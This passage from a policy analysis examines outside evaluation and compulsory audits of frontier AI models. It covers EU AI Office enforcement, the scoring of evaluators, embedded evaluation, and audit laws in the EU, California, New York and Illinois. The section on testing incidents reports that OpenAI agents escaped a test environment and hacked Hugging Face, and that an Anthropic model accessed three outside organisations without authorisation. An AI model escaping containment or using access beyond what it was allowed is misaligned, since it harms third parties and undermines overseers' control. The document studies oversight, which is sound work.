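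Z.ai reported the least restrictive terms for testers, with no limit on queries and no approval required before publication. But the only tester it named, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, is part of the Chinese government, which may have its own reasons for withholding a result.

### Dependence on access

Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that most third-party assessments still rely on public information and products. Evaluators who work this way don't depend on the developer, but they may not be able to tell whether it has softened or withheld bad results. To see more, they usually have to accept a contract on the company's terms. Evaluators therefore tend to get either independence or deep access, although the Code calls for both.

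This had changed little by September. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and companies, and potential conflicts of interest. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, said it was very difficult to ensure that test results revealed much beyond the specific test settings. Anka Reuel, who helped to draft the Code, said that tests of groups of interacting agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy) gave less reliable results than tests of single models.

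Regulators also had trouble getting access to models. In spring 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to selected technology partners and security companies. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported in May that the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model directly, while EU authorities had no access after "four to five meetings" with Anthropic. A Commission spokesman wouldn't say whether the Commission had asked for access. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model.

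The Code doesn't require evaluators to be European, so a test by the British institute can count towards a signatory's duty. But the Commission could not yet enforce a demand to examine the model, so it depended on what Anthropic chose to share.

### From dialogue to formal requests

During the first year, the AI Office relied on "technical compliance dialogues", in which it discussed risk assessments and safeguards with providers. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission called these dialogues its "first tool of choice". It said it would continue them after its powers took effect on 2 August 2026 and use formal powers where dialogue wasn't enough.

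An AI Office official said in March that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones had hesitated to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). Researchers and campaign groups urged the Commission to use its new powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the appeal, thought the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years".

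She wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models because it had so few staff. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that the office had 145 staff, including 38 in the safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team. The Commission had proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget.

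### The August requests

The AI Office most likely sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, the date given in Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm acts as a representative for model providers, so he may have seen the requests himself. An article on the legal site Mondaq gives 29 August, but this can't be right for the first requests, because Borak (2026) quoted a Commission spokesman about them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

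The spokesman said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models got questions on safety and about twenty got questions on copyright and training data (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). Some reports put the copyright group alone at more than 30, but Virkkunen's figures fit the spokesman's total better.

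In its safety requests, the AI Office asked companies what access they gave external evaluators and what they did about the evaluators' safety recommendations, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which summarises a Euractiv report. The office also asked how companies protected their models from theft, including by other AI systems, and how they monitored use after release.

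A company can give an outside evaluator good access, receive a critical report and still release the model unchanged. The Code requires the company to tell the AI Office whether and how outside evaluators' input affected its decision to release, but it doesn't have to account for each of their recommendations.

The AI Office also sent companies guidance on how to carry out external evaluations. Virkkunen said that models had become harder to assess, so evaluators needed strong expertise and enough time.

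### Does the Commission treat outside testing as compulsory?

In November Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Act obliges providers of very capable models to have external experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). This overstates the Act, because Article 55 doesn't mention external experts. Her description is closer to what signatories promised in the Code, though it leaves out the exceptions.

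The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, is worded more carefully. It calls external evaluators "a key element" of assessing and mitigating systemic risks under Article 55(1)(b), with the details set out in the Code. That provision is the best legal basis available, but it supports only a case-by-case argument that a particular company needed external evaluators.

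The difference matters most for companies that haven't signed the Code. Virkkunen confirmed that Chinese companies were among the recipients of the August requests, and none had signed as of January. If any of them got the safety questions, the AI Office is already asking non-signatories about outside evaluation. The Office clearly has the power to ask, but fining a company only because it had tested its model in-house would be much harder to defend in court.

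### Incidents during testing

Enforcement soon focused on two incidents from the summer of 2026. OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, also during testing.

Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but that it considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin (2026) relayed this account in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* but had not independently verified it. Virkkunen had by then publicly named both companies as recipients of requests, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

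On 6 November the AI Office sent the two companies further questions. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents to the Office, as the Act requires, but that the Office still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

The scientific panel contributed to the questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to identify every instance in which a model had breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and describe what they had since changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices.

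Lawyers disputed whether the Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption is a serious obstacle to applying the Act if an incident involved only an unreleased model. It is a weaker one for a model already on the market, whose provider must assess systemic risks that may stem from its development as well as its use. The case may therefore depend on which versions of the models were involved and whether they were available in the EU at the time.

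On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, according to Newpost's *Bloomberg* (2026). Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026) also attributes the news to Bloomberg, so both reports rely on the same source. Opening proceedings wouldn't mean that the Commission had found a breach.

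The Commission was also preparing to test models itself. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), it was building secure test environments for the most advanced models and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. Without such environments, the right to demand a model's weights would be hard to use safely. The Commission had also appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing and evaluation.

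### Grading the evaluators

The Code requires evaluators to be qualified and independent, but both requirements can be interpreted in many ways. The AI Office has begun developing a scoring system to settle disagreements about them.

In June 2026 the European Commission invited experts to a workshop on the subject. It selected participants for their experience in evaluating models or their influential work on AI governance (European Commission, *Call for participants*, 2026). Of the 20 organisations selected, 19 took part in the online meeting on 15 July, where the AI Office presented its proposal. Some participants were probably evaluators whom the system would later score. They know the work best, but they also have an interest in criteria they can meet.

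Under the proposal, evaluators should have expertise in the relevant field, such as biology, and the skills to assess systemic risk. They should also be independent, meaning free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence.

The AI Office described the feedback as positive but reported some questions and concerns. Participants asked it to clarify the scoring and commented on the criteria for financial and management independence. The Office responded at the meeting and in a written report in October. It called the report its current view, which it might revise as the field develops.

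Unsurprisingly, financial independence was difficult to score. A rule against payment would exclude a firm that earns most of its income from one AI company, but accept a non-profit that relies on that company's goodwill for access to its next model. A score can reflect degrees of dependence, but someone has to decide how much each kind of tie should count.

The AI Office also has to decide whether expertise can make up for weak independence. If it adds the two scores, a highly expert evaluator that depends heavily on one client could outscore a competent one with no such ties. Separate minimum scores would prevent this, but fewer evaluators would pass. More companies could then use the Code's exception for those that search for a qualified evaluator and fail to find one, so a stricter standard could lead to fewer outside evaluations, at least until more evaluators qualify.

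Companies may not be able to predict an evaluator's score exactly, because the AI Office has spoken only of sharing "(parts of)" the scoring system. Keeping some of it private would make the score harder to game, but a company that hired an evaluator in good faith might learn only afterwards that the AI Office considered the evaluator not independent enough.

The scoring system falls short of the accreditation scheme that Brundage and colleagues want, which would have tiered certificates and a separate body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It also doesn't apply to experts the Commission appoints for its own evaluations under Article 92, because the AI Office excluded them from the workshop's scope.

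### Embedded evaluation

An evaluator who gets a finished model for a few weeks may learn much about the model but little about how the company runs it. The incidents of 2026 happened inside companies' own test environments, which an outsider sending queries through an API wouldn't normally inspect.

On 27 November the AI Office announced an online workshop for January 2027 on a different approach, embedded evaluation. The European Commission's *Call for participants* defines this as giving qualified outsiders "employee-like access" to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period, so they can assess systemic risks. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to work more closely with outside evaluators.

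If an agent escapes its test environment in March and the company releases the model in June, an ordinary evaluator who arrives in May may never hear of the incident. An embedded evaluator could read the incident record, talk to the engineers and check whether they had fixed the cause. This work is closer to an audit, although an audit would also need stated criteria.

The AI Office left the main terms open and asked applicants for proposals. It asked whether evaluators should have access to training data, logs, incident records and models that companies use only internally, and whether companies should warn evaluators about new training methods. It also asked whether evaluators should stay continuously, stay for a fixed term or return periodically, and how to resolve disputes if evaluators want to widen an assessment halfway through. Under the contracts evaluators usually sign now, the company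 could refuse to widen the assessment.

The AI Office also asked whether embedded evaluators should be able to publish their terms, methods and findings, including what access the company refused. It asked when a company could delay or redact a report, and how redactions should be handled, for example with a note on what is missing and whether it affects the conclusions. Without such a note, a reader could mistake a heavily redacted report for a clean one.

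The AI Office also asked who should grade embedded evaluators, and suggested a regulator such as itself as one possibility. Much of the evaluators' earlier work may be confidential, which makes it hard for anyone else to judge. However, if the AI Office gave a high grade to an evaluator that then missed a serious danger, the Office might be reluctant to admit its mistake. It also raised the idea of rotating evaluators and imposing cooling-off periods, since people who spend months inside a company may start to adopt its views or hope for a job there.

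The published questions, which the AI Office describes as illustrative, don't cover who would pay. Months of work inside a company would cost far more than a short test, and an evaluator with one months-long contract could depend on it for most of its income. That could disqualify the evaluator under the Code's definition of independence.

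## Where else have legislators tried to require audits, and with what result?

The EU already requires yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms, and Illinois will require them of the largest AI developers from 2028. California's governor vetoed an audit requirement in 2024, and New York removed one from its law in March 2026, before it took effect.

### The EU's audits of online platforms

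The EU already imposes audits on large technology companies through the Digital Services Act (DSA), its 2022 law on online platforms. Article 37 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit at least once a year. Google, Meta and Microsoft all run services of this size. The DSA audits were already compulsory when Microsoft and Google argued against compulsory assessment of their models.

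The platform chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. The auditor must not sell the platform related non-audit services in the 12 months before or after the audit, and it can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Its fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gives a positive, positive with comments or negative opinion on whether the platform has met its duties. If the opinion is negative or positive with comments, the platform has a month to set out how it will respond to the auditor's recommendations. The Commission receives the report, and the public gets a version without confidential material.

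The auditor also checks whether the platform has kept its commitments under the DSA's voluntary codes of conduct. The AI Act has no such requirement, so if OpenAI promises in the Code of Practice not to store evaluators' inputs, no auditor has to check whether it kept the promise.

Large accounting firms carried out most of the first DSA audits, and the reports came out in late 2024. Hartmann and colleagues suspect such contractors of catering to their clients, and also mention a concern about "audit capture", in which a platform uses its market power against its auditors. Some duties are also vague. An auditor can easily check whether a platform has a working complaints form, but will find it much harder to judge whether its measures against disinformation are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". The DSA is therefore good evidence that the EU can pass a law requiring audits, but weaker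 evidence that such audits uncover much.

Under the DSA, vetted researchers as well as paid auditors can obtain data from platforms. Hartmann and colleagues criticise the AI Act for giving researchers no similar right, and want legislators to add one at least for high-risk systems.

Timing may explain part of the difference between the two laws. A DSA auditor examines a service that is already running, so a slow audit doesn't delay a launch. The outside testing in Spain's October 2023 paper would have had to finish before a company could release its model. But Spain also suggested regular checks by independent auditors after release, which were much closer to the DSA's audits, and those didn't become mandatory either.

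### California's veto and New York's amendment

California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in August 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost of over $100 million. From January 2026, developers of these models would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they complied with the law, and a state agency would have written binding rules for the audits. OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic, which had obtained amendments, thought its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

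Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it set stringent standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether it was used in a high-risk environment, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). France, Germany and Italy had made a similar argument against regulating foundation models a year earlier. Newsom objected to the whole bill, not to audits in particular, so the veto doesn't show that he would have rejected a narrower bill with an audit duty.

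MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that California's AI policy working group later recommended third-party audits. But the state's 2025 law on advanced models, SB 53, left them out.

New York came closer to requiring audits when its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in June 2025. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* lists third-party audits among the act's requirements. Large developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance and then publish a redacted report.

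New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the entire RAISE Act with the exact wording of a weaker California law. Legislators negotiated some stricter measures back in before she agreed to sign it in December 2025, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The National Law Review notes that the statute still contained the audit requirement when Hochul signed it, but Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the negotiated amendment "dropped this audit requirement entirely". Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*.

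The amendment also limited the heavier duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Large developers must still disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but a company that used none can comply by saying so.

### Illinois requires yearly audits

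The Illinois legislature passed an audit requirement two months after New York dropped its own. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate on 21 May 2026 and 110 to 0 in the House on 27 May. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois was the first state to require independent audits in this field.

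The duty applies to "large frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's upper tier covers more companies because it starts at 10<sup>25</sup> operations and has no revenue threshold.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires these companies to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new model. From 1 January 2028, they must also hire a third party every year to audit whether they have done so. The first audit reports may appear well after that date, because the framework duty starts on the same day and auditors need some conduct to examine.

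Neither the company nor its auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. Unlike the DSA, the Act sets no cooling-off period and no limit on how long an auditor can keep the same client. It also doesn't define "financial interest". A firm that had helped a developer write its framework might also try to audit it, although the auditing standards the Act requires it to follow would probably prevent this.

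Auditors get all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company can make them read it on its premises and restrict their notes. These precautions are sensible. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) cites a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a security review and later exploited it to access Capital One's banking data.

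Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which checks whether the framework is good enough. The Illinois audit is mainly a compliance review. Suppose a company's framework allows it to release any model that scores below 80 per cent on a test of pathogen skills. The auditor can check that the company ran the test and respected the limit, but doesn't have to judge whether 80 per cent is too high.

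An Illinois auditor doesn't have to test the model, which is the only thing an outside evaluator must do under the EU's Code. But the auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail, and an evaluator under the Code has no right to inspect those.

Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state authorities get only the redacted version, so they may miss some of the findings. A company that skips the audit risks a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation. These penalties are small for a company with billions in revenue, so compliance will depend partly on how much the company cares about its reputation.

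### Who supported the Illinois bill?

OpenAI and Anthropic testified in favour. OpenAI wanted a national standard focused on the most capable models and the worst potential harms, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026). Secure AI, a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation, also supported the audits.

TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. This is a fair criticism of any judgement about how safe a model is, but it applies less to a compliance audit, because an auditor can often check records to see whether a company ran a test it had promised.

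Start-ups with revenue below $500 million don't need an audit, though Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, called the audits an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers. Homewood and colleagues note that some costs of an outside review are fixed regardless of its scope, which is a good reason to exempt small companies but not OpenAI.

CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that the sponsors also amended the bill in response to concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others, clarifying auditors' qualifications, the content of the audit and the protection of company secrets. Legislators also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the House, was satisfied that specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the audits. The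 Act makes this easier by letting auditors contract with technical experts instead of employing them.

The law also lets a developer comply by following designated federal rules, but only if those rules require independent audits at least equivalent to the state's. Congress could still override the state law directly.

### California regulates the auditors

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 813 and Assembly Bill 1405. Neither law requires any developer to undergo an audit, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. The CBS News headline, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, wrongly suggests that they do.

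California regulates the people who carry out AI audits. From 1 January 2029, auditors must register with the state. They may not audit a company if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and they may not evaluate their own earlier work. Anyone who was responsible at a company for the subject of an audit must wait 12 months before auditing it. SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of state-approved "independent verification organizations".

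Developers have some incentive to use these auditors, since an audit can help reduce their legal liability for harm. OpenAI supported both bills. BSA, the software association that had welcomed the EU Code's protection of trade secrets, opposed them because it feared California would create a separate standard while national and international ones were still being developed.

California is responding to the shortage of auditors by setting standards for them before it requires audits, while Illinois has required audits first and expects qualified firms to meet the demand. California's registry probably won't vet auditors working under the Illinois law, because the registry covers audits of compliance with California's own rules.

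On 18 September, Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year. He also raised the possibility of placing verification organisations inside the leading AI companies, so California may still add a duty for developers.

### The promises of September 2026

Some companies had promised outside reviews well before these laws. Homewood and colleagues report that by 2025 Anthropic and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, had committed to commissioning reviews of whether they followed their own safety frameworks, and OpenAI had committed to outside audits of its security controls.

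On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and committed the company to embedded evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could see more than an Illinois auditor if the companies give them employee-like access. But no law requires either company to keep its promise or lets a regulator insist on particular terms.

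On 29 September, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the four layers of control in the one-page document. The company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outsider assesses both, and a committee of the board oversees the work.

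Under the accord, the outsider can be "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The accord doesn't define independence. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it also doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method, and it leaves the companies to develop standards together. As Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord is voluntary, so it creates no legal duty.

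Meta signed this accord after refusing to sign the EU's Code. The accord is much less specific than the Code, so Meta's signature is weak evidence that it would accept a binding audit. But the signatories acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", which could make it harder for them to argue later that outside audits are impossible.

### The measures compared

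| Measure | Whom does it cover? | What does the outsider check? | What makes the outsider independent? | Is the check compulsory? | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DSA, Article 37 | Platforms and search engines with 45 million monthly EU users | Compliance with the DSA and its codes of conduct | No related services for 12 months before or after; ten-year limit | Yes, yearly | In force |
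| California SB 1047 | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million in training costs | Compliance with the bill | State rules to follow | Yes, yearly from 2026 | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| New York RAISE Act, original text | Large developers | Compliance with the Act | Third-party auditor | Yes, yearly | Audit removed in March 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $500 million in revenue | Compliance with the Act and the company's framework; internal controls | No financial interest; fee independent of findings | Yes, yearly from 2028 | Signed in July 2026 |
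| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors | Compliance with California law | No ties that impair objectivity; no review of own work | No | Registration from 2029, or earlier under Newsom's order |
| White House accord | Six companies | Whether controls and monitoring work | "Independent", but undefined | No | Signed in September 2026 |
| Embedded-evaluator pledges | Anthropic and OpenAI | Risks inside the company | Not settled | No | Made in September 2026 |
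| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with a model in the upper tier | The model's capabilities, tendencies and safeguards | No financial, operational or management dependence | Only for signatories, with exceptions | Commission enforcement since August 2026 |

### Which conditions made a difference?

The two audit mandates that survived, in the DSA and the Illinois law, cover only large companies. SB 1047 and Spain's plan for very capable models also had high thresholds, but their audit mandates did not survive. A narrow scope may help an audit mandate pass, but it isn't enough. The same is true of a delayed start, since SB 1047 would have given developers more than a year to prepare.

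New York and Illinois offer the closest comparison. New York dropped a yearly compliance audit from its law, which ended up with the same revenue threshold and maximum penalties as the Illinois law. Those terms therefore can't explain why the two states differed on audits, but their governors' positions may. Governor Hochul wanted New York's law to match California's. Governor Pritzker signed a bill that went further, and he criticised Congress and the president for failing to pass similar legislation.

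Events may have mattered too. Hochul made her deal in December 2025, and by the time Illinois voted, Anthropic had decided that its Mythos model was too dangerous for general release. At the signing, Didech mentioned Mythos, a mass shooting "inspired" by AI, and the use of AI in an attack on a water utility, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. But the legislature voted before the testing incidents of summer 2026, so it didn't need a case of a leading company losing control of its agents.

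The clearest change between 2024 and 2026 was in OpenAI's position. It opposed SB 1047 but supported the Illinois bill, though both required yearly audits. Its stated reason was the need for a national standard. It may also have welcomed a check on its competitors. Homewood and colleagues point out that outside reviews can show one company that others are taking safety measures. The Illinois law also required little extra from companies that had already promised outside reviews. OpenAI's support probably made the bill easier to pass, but the unanimous House vote suggests it might have passed anyway.

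In all three states, legislators voted for compulsory audits, and governors stopped two of the three attempts. The European Parliament never asked for a compulsory audit of foundation models. Spain proposed outside testing on behalf of the Council, but the requirement disappeared while the presidency was consulting the other governments. The American cases therefore make it plausible that resistance from governments explains the EU outcome, though they can't show whether any government objected, or which one.

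These conclusions rest on very few cases. Only the Illinois mandate applies to AI developers, and nobody has yet carried out an audit under it. If Pritzker had vetoed the bill, every proposal in the table to require audits of AI developers would have failed, including one that OpenAI and Anthropic had supported.
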